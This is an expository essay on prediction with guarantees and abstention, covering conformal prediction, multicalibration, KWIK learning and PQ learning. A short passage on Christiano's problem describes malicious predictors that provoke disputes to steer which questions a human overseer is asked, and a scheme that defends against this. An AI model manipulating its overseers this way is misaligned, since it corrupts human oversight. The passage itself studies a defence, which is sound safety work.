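Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, explain the difference with the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 4% of her patients are under 25, her ranges could be wrong for all of them and still be right for 95% of patients on average, as long as they are right for 99% of the others.

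*Conformal prediction* provides the average guarantee for any model, however poor. In the common version, split conformal prediction, the doctor tests a finished model on 19 patients who were not used to train it. She then sorts the 19 errors by size. If the 18th smallest is 6 mmHg and the model predicts a drop of 12 mmHg for the next patient, she gives a range of 6 to 18 mmHg.

This range has a 90% chance of being right if the 20 patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival was equally likely. The new patient's miss is then equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case it is no larger than 6. This requires no other assumption about the patients or the model, so a bad model's ranges also have a 90% chance of being right, but they are wide.

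Every patient gets the same margin of 6, so this form of the method isn't local. The guarantee is also weaker for selective prediction. Suppose the hospital uses a program's diagnosis when the conformal set contains a single label and abstains when it contains both. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all the misses fall on the accepted scans. If the average miss rate is 10% and the hospital accepts half the scans, up to 20% of the accepted diagnoses may be wrong. In general, the guarantee only limits selective risk to $\alpha$ divided by the selector's coverage.

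### Why no method can promise it at every input

Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can provide the strongest guarantee without assumptions about the data. In Barber and colleagues' restatement, any method that provides it for every possible distribution must give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

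In rough outline, suppose the input includes a measurement so fine that no two patients share a value, and fix a value $x_0$. Compare the real population with an imaginary one that differs only in a tiny band around $x_0$, where every patient's blood pressure drops by exactly $z$. If the band is narrow enough, the doctor's records almost certainly contain nobody from it, so her data and the range she announces at $x_0$ look the same in both populations. In the imaginary population, that range must contain $z$ with probability at least 90%. But $z$ could have been any number, so her range must contain every number with probability at least 90%, and its expected length is infinite.

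One method does meet the requirement, by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set otherwise. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) rederives the impossibility from the theory of statistical tests. The result doesn't apply to inputs that recur exactly, such as the 1,024 descriptions built from yes/no features, but a guarantee for each of those inputs requires a lot of data.

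Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker demand, a hit rate of 95% in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to meet it is to ask for 99.5% on average. A group with a tenth of the patients and a miss rate above 5% would push the overall miss rate above 0.5%, so no such group can exist. The ranges are then very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. The demand is hard to meet because it covers every group of that size, including groups defined by the last decimal places of a finely measured input, and those digits could happen to pick out the patients with the strangest outcomes.

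One way out is to restrict the groups to patients who resemble one another, which works if only a few features describe each patient. The relevant measure is the *VC dimension* of the collection of groups, the largest number of points from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If the groups are balls in a space of $d$ features, the VC dimension is $d+1$. Barber and colleagues show that a slightly stronger form of the guarantee is again no better than the crude method when the VC dimension is at least $2n+2$, where $n$ is the number of labelled cases. A hospital that compared million-pixel scans pixel by pixel would need more than about half a million labelled scans to escape this result, but it could avoid the problem by comparing them on a handful of well-chosen features.

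A guarantee on the average miss rate also limits how many inputs can have a high miss rate, though it doesn't identify them. If the miss rate averages 5%, at most 10% of inputs can have a miss rate of 50% or more, since a larger share would push the average above 5%. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) derives bounds of this kind that hold for any data, and a tighter one that uses the variance of the miss rate across inputs. If the miss rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, Cantelli's inequality reduces that 10% to about 1.2%. The variance is hard to estimate because, with one outcome per input, a uniform 5% miss rate looks the same in the data as a mixture of certain hits and certain misses. Colombo calls the tighter bound model-dependent, and some such dependence looks unavoidable.

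*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) sets an intermediate target. It treats the hit rate as a function of the input and controls that function's overall size instead of its value at each point. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) addresses how to measure how far a given method falls short of the pointwise guarantee, and calls such evaluation a missing piece of practical conformal prediction.

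### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from another way of writing the pointwise guarantee. The hit rate is exactly $1-\alpha$ at essentially every input if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,\big(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\big] = 0$$

for every function $f$. Here $f$ gives weights to the inputs. Constant weights yield the average guarantee. Weights of 1 inside a group and 0 outside yield the guarantee for that group, and weights piled up around one input approach the guarantee at that input. The user picks a class of functions, and the size of the class determines how local the guarantee is.

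Their method generalises the doctor's margin of 6 mmHg. Instead of one margin for everybody, it fits a sum with a term for each group the patient belongs to. The result might be 5 for all patients, plus 3 for those under 25, plus 2 for diabetics, so a diabetic of 23 gets a margin of 10. For a miss rate of 10%, the fit minimises a total penalty, which adds 0.9 for each mmHg by which an error exceeds its margin and 0.1 for each mmHg by which it falls short. At the minimum, changing any group's term can't reduce the total, which means that (apart from ties) 10% of the errors in each group exceed their margins.

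The new patient's miss is still unknown, so the method tries each possible outcome. It adds that outcome to the data, refits the margins, and keeps the outcome in the set if the resulting miss is within the margin. The fit treats the new patient the same as the old ones, so the earlier exchangeability argument still applies.

With $k$ groups and $n$ calibration cases, the hit rate in group $G$ is at least $1-\alpha$ and, if the misses vary continuously, at most

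$$1-\alpha+\frac{k}{(n+1)\,P(X\in G)}$$

The groups may overlap. With 20 groups, 10,000 cases and a target of 90%, the hit rate lies between 90% and 92% in a group with a tenth of the patients. In a group with a hundredth of them, the upper limit exceeds 100%, so it has no effect. Patients in the small group are still guaranteed a hit rate of at least 90%, but their ranges may be needlessly wide. Gibbs and colleagues also give a randomised version that hits the target exactly. Vovk and colleagues proposed an earlier method in 2003 that gives exact guarantees but can't handle overlapping groups. Another earlier method, from Barber and colleagues, can be far too cautious because it uses the widest margin of any group the patient is in.

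If the number of terms exceeds the number of calibration cases, the fit can pass through every data point. Every conceivable outcome then qualifies, and the range becomes the whole number line, which is how the impossibility result shows up in practice. For richer classes of weights, Gibbs and colleagues add a penalty that keeps the fit smooth. This loses the exact guarantee, but the method can estimate the shortfall for each weighting, and on simulated data the estimates matched the observed hit rates.

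The weights can also represent a change in the population. A guarantee that holds separately for rare and ordinary scans still holds when the new clinic adds its many rare cases, as long as the relation between scans and outcomes stays the same. The guarantee covers only shifts the user included in the class. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) warns that most methods for local guarantees assume an unchanged population, and that under other shifts they may lose even the average guarantee.

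### Multicalibration

A selector that compares $r(x)$ with $c(x)$ needs a probability of error, and a prediction set doesn't supply one directly. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the counterpart of a group guarantee for probabilities. Roth and Tolbert define it using reference classes. A model is multicalibrated to within $\epsilon$ on a collection of classes if, in every class, its average prediction differs from the actual frequency by at most $\epsilon$. The model's own output can help define a class, as in "women over 50 to whom the model gives a 20% chance of error".

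Repeated repair can get a model there. If a score gives every scan a 3% chance of error, but scans from the portable machine, a tenth of the total, have an error rate of 12%, the repair is to raise the score by 9 percentage points on those scans. This lowers the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, by $0.09^2 \times 0.1 \approx 0.0008$. The next step is to find another class where the average is off. One repair may spoil an earlier one, but each large enough repair lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and since the Brier score can't go below zero, the process must end. The repaired model is therefore also more accurate than the original, at least by Brier score.

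How much data this takes depends mainly on the rarest class. The number of classes enters the bound only through its logarithm, because one case can serve many classes at once. With the ten yes/no features again, each answer equally common and independent of the others, and an error rate of 1% throughout, the cost of estimating each rate to within half a point is:

| Classes defined by | Number of classes | Share of inputs in each | Labelled cases needed |
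|---|---|---|---|
| no features | 1 | all | 1,500 |
| one answer | 20 | 1/2 | 3,000 |
| two answers | 180 | 1/4 | 6,100 |
| five answers | 8,064 | 1/32 | 49,000 |
| all ten answers | 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1.6 million |

These figures give 95% confidence for each class separately. Getting all 8,064 rates right at once takes roughly five times as many cases, still far fewer than the full set of 1,024 descriptions requires.

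The less demanding rows give no control over combinations of features. Suppose the program never errs when two features have the same answer, errs 4% of the time when they differ, and has an overall error rate of 2% in each class defined by one answer. A score of 2% everywhere is then multicalibrated on those classes but wrong at every input. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), which refines scores for whether a language model's answer is correct, describes both ends of the scale. If one group is medicine, the scores are right on average over medical questions. If the groups single out each input, only the best possible predictor can be multicalibrated, and nobody has enough data to find it.

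Greater precision also requires more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound on the amount needed, which holds even for small collections of groups. For ordinary probabilities, the amount grows as $1/\epsilon^3$, where $\epsilon$ is the calibration error allowed, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times when estimating a single error rate. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) credits the exponent of 3 to earlier work.

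Multicalibration is nonetheless used in large systems. According to Meta's own figures in *MCGrad* (2025), the company uses the paper's algorithm on hundreds of models, which together make over a million predictions a second. Meta also reports that in live comparisons the algorithm beat Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts all scores along one curve, on 24 of 27 models.

Roth and Tolbert use the same repair step to argue that the reference class problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions. Suppose two models fit every class anyone has checked but often disagree. The cases where the first model gives a clearly higher probability than the second form one group, and those where it gives a clearly lower one form another. At least one group is large, and the actual frequency in that group can't match both models, so at least one model is wrong there. The procedure repairs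 that model and repeats. If the initial models are reasonably good, about 34,000 labelled cases are enough to bring the two within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases, whatever the number of features.

That figure leaves out constant factors, and 5 percentage points is a loose tolerance when the choice is between error rates of 1% and 5%. By the same formula, a tolerance of half a point requires more than 100 million cases. Roth and Tolbert also accept that the problem remains for any one person, who may be among the 5%.

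### Choosing the groups, and assuming more

For selective prediction, the groups the selector creates are the most useful. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model, the auditor, to estimate how reliable a classifier is at each input. It then divides the inputs at auditor scores of, say, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and applies the method of Gibbs and colleagues to the six overlapping groups this produces. If the hospital accepts predictions with an auditor score above 0.9, the guarantee covers those inputs as a group, so misses can no longer be concentrated among them unnoticed. As the divisions became finer, the guarantee would approach one that holds at each value of the score.

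A score is a single number, so covering its range takes little data. The earlier formula gives about 15,000 cases for ten equally common bands. In Dawid's terms, the hospital gives up detail for robustness. Two scans with the same score can still have very different chances of error, and only a better score can distinguish them.

A guarantee more local than one for a chosen group requires an assumption about how inputs are related. The usual assumption is *smoothness*, meaning that similar inputs have similar distributions of outcomes. This rules out the odd band around $x_0$ that made the pointwise guarantee impossible. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) builds a conformal set from the nearest neighbours of the given input and proves a lower bound on the hit rate at that input under local regularity conditions.

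However, the neighbours have to be near the given input, and with many features they aren't. If cases are spread evenly over ten features, only about one in 10 million is close to the input on every feature, where close means within a tenth of that feature's range. Finding 1,500 neighbours would then take some 15 billion cases. Smoothness is most useful when only a few features matter much, which is a further assumption.

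The alternative is to assume that the true rule belongs to a known class of hypotheses. If it does, and all the hypotheses that have not been ruled out give the same answer at a single input, that answer is right, even when nobody has seen a similar case.

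## When the hypotheses that fit the data agree about this input

Several hypotheses can fit the data and still give the same answer at a particular input. Suppose a learner has to predict how far a hidden point is from any place on a flat map. It knows that the point is 5 km from both a church and a mill, and that the mill is 6 km east of the church. Two positions fit equally well, one 4 km north of the midpoint between the buildings and the other 4 km south of it. These positions are mirror images across the line through the church and the mill, so any place on that line is equally far from the two positions. At the midpoint, the answer is 4 km whichever position is right. At the northern position, the answer is either 0 or 8 km, so the learner should abstain.

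The example, apart from its numbers, comes from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). Someone applying an all-or-nothing rule might well reject this learner because it can't determine where the point is, and would then lose a correct prediction for every place on the line. Doubt about which hypothesis is true matters only at inputs where the surviving hypotheses disagree. Everywhere else, their shared prediction is right if any one of them is true, and the approach's weak point is its reliance on that condition.

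### Knows what it knows

Li and colleagues turned this idea into a standard for learning algorithms, which they called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". The learner starts with a class $H$ of hypotheses, an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a permitted failure probability $\delta$. The environment picks the true function $h^*$ from $H$ and then presents inputs one at a time, in whatever order is worst for the learner. At each input the learner predicts or abstains. A run fails if any prediction is off by more than $\epsilon$, and the probability of a failed run must be at most $\delta$. When the learner abstains, it observes the correct output, sometimes with noise. The number of abstentions must stay below a bound $B(\epsilon, \delta)$, however long the run.

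The standard assumes nothing about how the inputs arise, so the guarantee holds under distribution shift. It also requires accuracy at every input where the learner predicts, which no useful method can achieve without assumptions. The assumption here is that $h^*$ belongs to $H$, which learning theorists call *realizability*.

For a finite class $H$ and noiseless labels, a simple method called the *enumeration algorithm* meets the standard. It keeps a list of the hypotheses that fit every label observed so far, starting with all of $H$. If they all give the same output for an input, it predicts that output. Otherwise it abstains, observes the correct output, and deletes every hypothesis that gave a different one.

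Li and colleagues illustrate it with a bar. One patron is an instigator, who starts a fight whenever he or she is present. Another is a peacemaker, who prevents any fight. The owner knows this much but not who they are, and wants to predict from the list of people present whether there will be a fight. Take four patrons, Ann, Bob, Cleo and Dan. There are 4 × 3 = 12 hypotheses, one for each choice of instigator and peacemaker. Five nights might go like this:

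| Night | Present | Hypotheses predicting a fight | Hypotheses predicting none | Owner | Outcome | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | 0 | 12 | predicts no fight | no fight | 12 |
| 2 | Ann, Bob | 4 | 8 | abstains | fight | 4 |
| 3 | Cleo, Dan | 0 | 4 | predicts no fight | no fight | 4 |
| 4 | Ann, Cleo | 1 | 3 | abstains | no fight | 3 |
| 5 | Ann, Bob, Cleo | 1 | 2 | abstains | no fight | 2 |

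On the first night the owner knows nothing about any of the patrons, but can predict that there will be no fight because everyone is there, including the peacemaker. The fight on the second night shows that the instigator is Ann or Bob and the peacemaker is Cleo or Dan. The owner can therefore predict no fight on the third night, when only Cleo and Dan come, despite never having seen that group before. After five nights Cleo must be the peacemaker, and the instigator could still be either Ann or Bob. Even so, the owner can predict the outcome for 12 of the 16 possible groups. The other four are the groups without Cleo that include exactly one of Ann and Bob. If the owner abstains on a night with one of these groups, the outcome will identify the instigator.

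The algorithm abstains at most $|H|-1$ times. It abstains only when at least two surviving hypotheses disagree, and at most one of the conflicting outputs can be correct, so it deletes at least one hypothesis after each abstention. It never deletes $h^*$, which always gives the correct output, so the list of $|H|$ hypotheses can shrink at most $|H|-1$ times. The algorithm's predictions are always right because it predicts only when all the survivors agree, and $h^*$ is one of them.

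With $n$ patrons, the bound is $n(n-1)-1$ abstentions. An owner who only remembered the outcome for each group could abstain up to $2^n$ times. For 20 patrons, the two limits are 379 and more than a million.

An infinite class of hypotheses can require only a few abstentions. The hidden point could be anywhere on the map, so there are infinitely many hypotheses, but three abstentions are enough to locate it. The first places the point on a circle, and the second narrows the circle to at most two positions. The third determines which position is correct, as long as it is made at a place off the line through the first two.

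### Why richer classes are hard

Suppose exactly one of a hospital's million possible scan types is malignant, and nobody knows which. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) uses such a class, called *singletons*, to show how badly KWIK can do. Each benign label rules out only one of the million hypotheses. Until the malignant type turns up, any new type might be the malignant one, so the learner may have to abstain 999,999 times. A learner that called everything benign would make one mistake and then know which type is malignant.

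Conjunctions, which are rules such as "malignant only if features 2, 5 and 9 are all present", pose the same problem. Li and colleagues report that a learner allowed to guess can learn any conjunction of $n$ features with at most $n+1$ mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ abstentions. For 40 features, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with about a million abstentions.

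The method can fail even when the unknown rule is a single cut-off. Suppose a tumour is malignant whenever some measurement between 0 and 1 exceeds an unknown value. An adversary can always choose the next input between the highest value known to be benign and the lowest known to be malignant, so there is no limit to the number of abstentions. If the inputs instead come at random from a fixed distribution, the chance that a new measurement falls in that gap after $n$ labels is roughly $2/(n+1)$, which adds up to about 28 abstentions over a million patients. This class is therefore difficult only because the guarantee must hold for any sequence of inputs.

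Noise makes a KWIK learner abstain more often, because one label no longer rules a hypothesis out. To learn the chance that a coin lands heads, the learner needs $\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ abstentions, or about 740 to be 95% sure of getting within 5 percentage points. For linear functions of $d$ variables, Li and colleagues give a bound of $d$ abstentions without noise and roughly $d^3/\epsilon^4$ with it. According to *Reliable prediction*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, it is hard to prove KWIK learnability for anything more complicated than a small finite set of hypotheses or a class of linear predictors.

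### Allowing a few mistakes

Sayedi and colleagues found that allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions. With 10,000 hypotheses, the learner counts at each input how many of those remaining are in the minority. If there are fewer than 100, it predicts the majority's label, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention rules out at least 100 hypotheses, so there can be at most 100 abstentions before the first mistake. A mistake rules out the majority and leaves fewer than 100 hypotheses, which the enumeration algorithm can handle with fewer than 100 further abstentions. The total is below 200, compared with 9,999 when no mistakes are allowed.

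The problem is equivalent to an old puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to go up one floor at a time. With two, you can drop the first from widely spaced floors until it breaks, then use the second to check the floors you skipped since the last safe drop. In general, a learner allowed $k$ mistakes needs at most $(k+1)|H|^{1/(k+1)}$ abstentions.

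Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, worked out the best possible trade-off for any class. For a cut-off with $N$ possible values, the worst-case number of mistakes and abstentions together is the largest $t$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k+1}\binom{t}{i} \le N$$

With 10,000 possible cut-offs, the formula gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Mistakes and abstentions together, at worst |
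|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 |
| 1 | 140 |
| 2 | 39 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 13 | 13 |

In the last row the learner never abstains. It always follows the majority, and each mistake at least halves the number of survivors.

These figures show how many mistakes to allow when errors are weighed against abstentions, as in the local rule. If an error is as bad as 50 abstentions, the worst-case total loss, counted in abstentions, is at most 189 with one mistake allowed, 137 with two and 169 with three, so allowing two is best. If an error is as bad as 200 abstentions, allowing one is best. Forbidding mistakes gives the lowest bound only when an error is at least as bad as about 9,860 abstentions. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) treats KWIK, which forbids mistakes, as the limiting case in which an error carries infinite loss.

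The more recent *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) restricts the adversary instead. Genuine inputs are drawn at random from a fixed but unknown distribution, and the adversary may insert as many others as it likes. All the labels are correct, and abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty. The learner tries to limit both its mistakes and its needless abstentions on genuine inputs. If the adversary fixes its insertions in advance, the paper's algorithm can keep each to roughly $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ rounds, for any class of finite VC dimension. As $T$ grows, both therefore approach zero as a share of the rounds, even for cut-offs, which are unlearnable against an ordinary adversary.

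Some trade-off between mistakes and needless abstentions is provably unavoidable. There is a class of VC dimension 1, the lowest value for a nontrivial class, on which every learner can be forced to make either at least $T^{\alpha}/32$ expected mistakes or at least $T^{1-\alpha}/2$ expected needless abstentions, for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Whether learners can cope in general with an adversary that reacts to their behaviour is still open. The algorithm works for linear classifiers and some other structured classes.

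### Unanimous prediction

The enumeration algorithm has to check every hypothesis that fits the data, which it can't do if there are infinitely many. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, found a task where checking two is enough. Their system translates questions about geography into database queries. It learns from phrases paired with the symbols in the correct query, but the training data doesn't specify which word produces which symbol.

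Suppose the system has seen "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa". Four word-to-symbol mappings fit these examples, because the symbol for a city could come from "cities" or "in", and the symbol for area could come from "area" or "of". All four give the same query for "area of Ohio". Taking the words and symbols of "cities in Ohio", subtracting those of "cities in Iowa", and adding those of "area of Iowa" also gives this result. The phrase "area in Ohio" differs by only one word, but the four mappings give four different outputs for it, so the system abstains.

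Li and colleagues had used the same arithmetic for an agent learning what roads cost. Each road's cost is a weighted sum of three features, with unknown weights. If a road with features [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1, a road with [0, 1, 1] must cost 2. Ordinary regression could instead pick just one of the sets of weights that fit the data. In their example, such weights make the cheapest route appear to cost 14 when it really costs 12, so the agent keeps taking a route that costs 13 and never learns that the other is cheaper.

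To check whether all the mappings agree, Khani and colleagues first let a word produce fractional amounts of a symbol. The mappings that fit the data then form a convex set, and the output for any phrase is a linear function of the mapping. The system picks one mapping inside the set and another at random from a small ball around it. If any mappings in the set disagree about a phrase, these two give the same output with probability zero, so when their outputs match, all the mappings agree. Allowing fractional mappings can only add disagreements, which can reduce coverage but not accuracy.

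They tested a looser version of the idea, which also allows negative amounts, on GeoQuery, a standard set of 880 questions about US geography. They used 600 questions for training and 280 for testing. The system recovered all the right symbols for 70% of the test questions and a complete query for 59%, with no errors. The best system at the time answered 91.1% correctly but had no way to identify which answers were safe.

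This happened even though the assumptions were false for real English, which is encouraging. But the result rests on only about 165 complete queries, and a system with a true error rate of 1.8% would get all of them right about one time in twenty. Khani and colleagues had also adapted the class to the data. They merged two symbols, removed training questions that the fitted mapping couldn't reproduce exactly, and used pairs of words because "largest" means something different in "largest river" and "largest city".

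### Inductive ambiguity and Christiano's problem

KWIK comes close to the guarantee that Taylor and colleagues want for safety-critical systems. The wider task, which they call *inductive ambiguity identification*, is to detect when the training data don't determine the right answer, as in the tank parable, and to ask a person only then.

This is different from asking about borderline cases of a rule the system has already adopted. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* imagines a tank classifier that already classifies pictures by brightness and asks its user to label random patterns of middling brightness. The user, baffled, labels them all "not a tank". The classifier then labels only very bright pictures as tanks, which makes it more precise about the wrong concept. The questions helped little because none of them tested brightness against a rival explanation.

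Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed a version of the problem in which human attention is very scarce. A system answers 100,000 questions a day by predicting what a person would say, and the person has time to check only one of them. A day is bad if any of the predictions is unacceptable. Christiano assumes that some good-enough predictor exists, and that the system's total log loss is at most 10 bits worse than that predictor's over any sequence of checked questions. (A forecast that gave probability $p$ to what happened has a log loss of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits.) He asks how many bad days we must accept.

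If the person checks one question at random each day, the system can have up to 1,000,000 bad days, or about 2,700 years of them. We assume that on a bad day, the system's expected loss over all 100,000 questions is at least 1 bit worse than the good predictor's. A random check catches, on average, a hundred-thousandth of that difference. The system can lose only 10 bits in total before it must predict well, but losing them this slowly can take 10 × 100,000 bad days.

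Now suppose that the system averages explicit hypotheses, and that at least a thousandth of them are good enough. The person can then check the question on which the hypotheses disagree most, and Christiano states that standard techniques limit the bad days to 1,000. The argument is simplest when there are 1,000 hypotheses that give definite answers and exactly one is good. On a day when the remaining hypotheses agree about every question, they agree with the good one, and the day goes well. On any other day, checking a disputed question rules out at least one hypothesis, so there can be at most 999 such days, however many questions the system answers each day.

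If the good hypotheses start with a thousandth of the weight, the average gives the observed answers at least a thousandth of the probability that the good hypotheses gave them. The average's total log loss can therefore exceed that of the good hypotheses by at most $\log_2 1{,}000$, or about 10 bits.

Christiano doubted that any strategy could do better than about 1,000 in the worst case, because there might be a thousand equally plausible models that each give an unusual answer to one question. As in the singleton problem, each check would then eliminate only one model.

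The method fails for an *opaque* predictor, such as a large neural network, which outputs probabilities but has no list of hypotheses to inspect. If it gives "yes" a probability of 50%, half of its hypotheses might, in effect, predict "yes" with certainty and the other half "no", in which case it would learn a lot from a check. Or it might have learned correctly that people answer this question as if tossing a coin, so a check would teach it nothing. We need to find a question where the system does worse than the good predictor, but the system's own probabilities don't reveal that difference.

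One could ask the predictor to find questions that it will answer badly. Checking the ones it finds corrects it, and it could also learn from the ones it overlooks, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. But a bad score on a question doesn't show that anyone could have done better, so the search may keep returning questions whose answers are simply unpredictable. Christiano left the problem open.

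Searching for questions on which the predictors disagree carries a risk, even when the predictors are explicit. *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors*, a reply to Christiano, considers a set in which one predictor is good and the others may be malicious. A malicious predictor could disagree about some strange question to get the person asked about it, with harmful results. The reply proposes taking questions as they arrive and asking the person only when predictors with good records disagree about the current one. A bad predictor could still wait for a suitable question to arrive, but it couldn't invent one.

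This is KWIK learning with a human fallback, and it changes the demands on the person. With 1,000 predictors that give definite answers, the person has to answer at most 999 questions in all, but hundreds of them might come on the first morning. The reply also acknowledges that a disagreement may come when stopping the system would be harmful, and suggests a deliberately weak search for disputed questions that are likely to come up soon.

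### When none of the hypotheses is right

All these guarantees need a true, or at least good enough, hypothesis in the set. In the bar example, suppose that Ann and Bob both start fights, while Cleo stops them. None of the owner's 12 hypotheses allows two instigators, but the five nights in the table would have gone the same way. On the sixth night Ann comes alone. The two surviving hypotheses disagree, so the owner abstains. There is a fight, which leaves only the hypothesis that Ann is the instigator. On the seventh night Bob comes alone. The owner has no other hypothesis left to disagree with this one, so he predicts a quiet evening, but there is a fight.

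The owner will at least see the fight, which rules out the last hypothesis and proves that the truth was never in the class. The owner should then reject the whole model. But in the KWIK protocol a learner observes the correct output only when it abstains, so a learner that is wrongly certain might never observe the output that reveals its error. Li and colleagues require the limit on abstentions to hold even if the truth lies outside the class, but they don't require accurate predictions in that case, which they list as an open problem. Spot checks on confident predictions would help, but they require extra labels.

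Abstaining more can't always make up for a hypothesis class that is slightly wrong. Zhang and Chaudhuri assume that the best hypothesis is right on all but at most $l$ inputs. For example, the only hypothesis might be "every scan is benign", with one exception among infinitely many possible scans. A learner allowed no mistakes must abstain on every new scan until it has seen the exception, because any scan could be the exception. If the learner is allowed one mistake, it never needs to abstain. In general, a learner that must make fewer than $l$ mistakes may have to abstain without limit, even if the class contains only one hypothesis.

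Allowing somewhat more than $l$ mistakes makes the problem manageable again. With 10,000 hypotheses, 5 exceptions and 8 mistakes allowed, Zhang and Chaudhuri's bound on the total number of mistakes and abstentions is about 245. This approach is no use where one mistake would be a disaster. Taylor and colleagues point to a version of KWIK by Szita and Szepesvári that tolerates some kinds of wrong hypothesis class, but the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear functions.

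Doubt about whether the class contains the true hypothesis also limits how far to trust agreement. Let $q$ be the probability, given everything seen so far, that one of the surviving hypotheses is true. When the surviving hypotheses agree about an input, their prediction can be wrong only if none of them is true, so the probability of error is at most $1-q$. If an error is as bad as 50 abstentions, the hospital can safely use every unanimous prediction when $q$ is at least 98%. Below that, it needs some other reason to trust the prediction. Even if none of the hypotheses is true, they may still be right about most inputs, as the GeoQuery results suggest, but the hospital can't tell which inputs those are from agreement alone.

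Enlarging the class can raise $q$, but it can also lead to more abstentions. If the owner of the bar allows any number of instigators, there are 28 hypotheses instead of 12, and the limit on abstentions rises from 11 to 27. The larger class contains the truth, but on the seventh night the hypotheses that still fit the data disagree about Bob, so the owner abstains. The owner could even admit every possible rule for which of the 16 groups fight. That makes 65,536 hypotheses, and one of them is certain to be true as long as the same group always behaves the same way. But for any group the owner hasn't yet seen, half of the remaining rules predict a fight and half don't, so the owner always abstains.

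## Rejecting a whole test set or rejecting single points

The learners described so far had to judge each input as it arrived. But a hospital that brings a program to a new site can often first collect a batch of scans there, without diagnoses, and compare them with the scans used to train the program. Theorists have studied learners that use this comparison to accept or reject the whole batch, and learners that use it to abstain on individual inputs.

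In both versions, the training inputs come from a distribution $P$, and an unknown rule $f$ from a known class $C$ determines their labels. The *test set* is a batch of unlabelled inputs from another distribution $Q$, which can differ from $P$ in any way, but the rule $f$ stays the same. If a learner has to predict on every input, its accuracy cannot be guaranteed, because the inputs from $Q$ might all be unlike any in the training data.

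### Two definitions

*Testable learning with distribution shift*, or TDS learning, is the all-or-nothing version, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. The learner either rejects the test set or accepts it and outputs a classifier $h$. For a chosen error level $\epsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$, it must satisfy two conditions, each with probability at least $1-\delta$:

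- *Soundness*: if the learner accepts, then $P_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq f(x)] \le \epsilon$.
- *Completeness*: if $Q = P$, the learner accepts.

Completeness rules out a learner that rejects everything. But it applies only when there is no shift, so the definition allows a learner to reject a test set over any shift, even a slight, harmless one.

*PQ learning*, named after the two distributions, is the selective version. It comes from Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*. The learner outputs a classifier $h$ and a selector $g$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ both of these must hold:

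$$P_{x \sim Q}[h(x) \neq f(x) \text{ and } g(x) = 1] \le \epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad P_{x \sim P}[g(x) = 0] \le \epsilon$$

The first condition limits undetected errors as a share of all inputs from the test distribution, so if the selector accepts only half of the inputs, selective risk can be as high as $2\epsilon$.

The second condition looks odd, because it limits abstentions on the *training* distribution, where nobody needs predictions any more. No learner could limit abstentions on $Q$ in the same way, since $Q$ may have nothing in common with $P$. But a limit on $P$ implies one on $Q$ that loosens as the distributions move apart:

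$$P_{x \sim Q}[g(x)=0] \;\le\; P_{x \sim P}[g(x)=0] + |P-Q|_{TV}$$

The last term is the *total variation distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 90% of test inputs come from $P$ and the other 10% could never occur under $P$, the distance is 0.1. A PQ learner with $\epsilon$ = 1% then abstains on at most about 11% of test inputs.

### One test set, judged both ways

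Suppose at most one of a million scan types is malignant. The hospital has 1,000 labelled training scans, all benign. Its test set also contains 1,000 scans, of which 900 come from the same distribution as the training scans. Because there are so many types, 300 of these 900 are of types that happen to be missing from the training data, and no two of the 300 share a type. The remaining 100 scans are foreign and all belong to a single type, T, which never occurred at the old site.

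The surviving hypotheses are that no type is malignant, or that some type missing from the training data is malignant. The enumeration algorithm abstains wherever these hypotheses disagree, so it would abstain on 400 scans.

A TDS learner with $\epsilon$ = 1% has to reject the whole test set. Whichever label it gave type T, that label would be wrong on 100 scans, or 10% of the set, under some surviving hypothesis. A PQ learner can abstain on type T and label everything else benign. At most one type is malignant, and each of the 300 unfamiliar types occurs only once, so the PQ learner makes at most one error.

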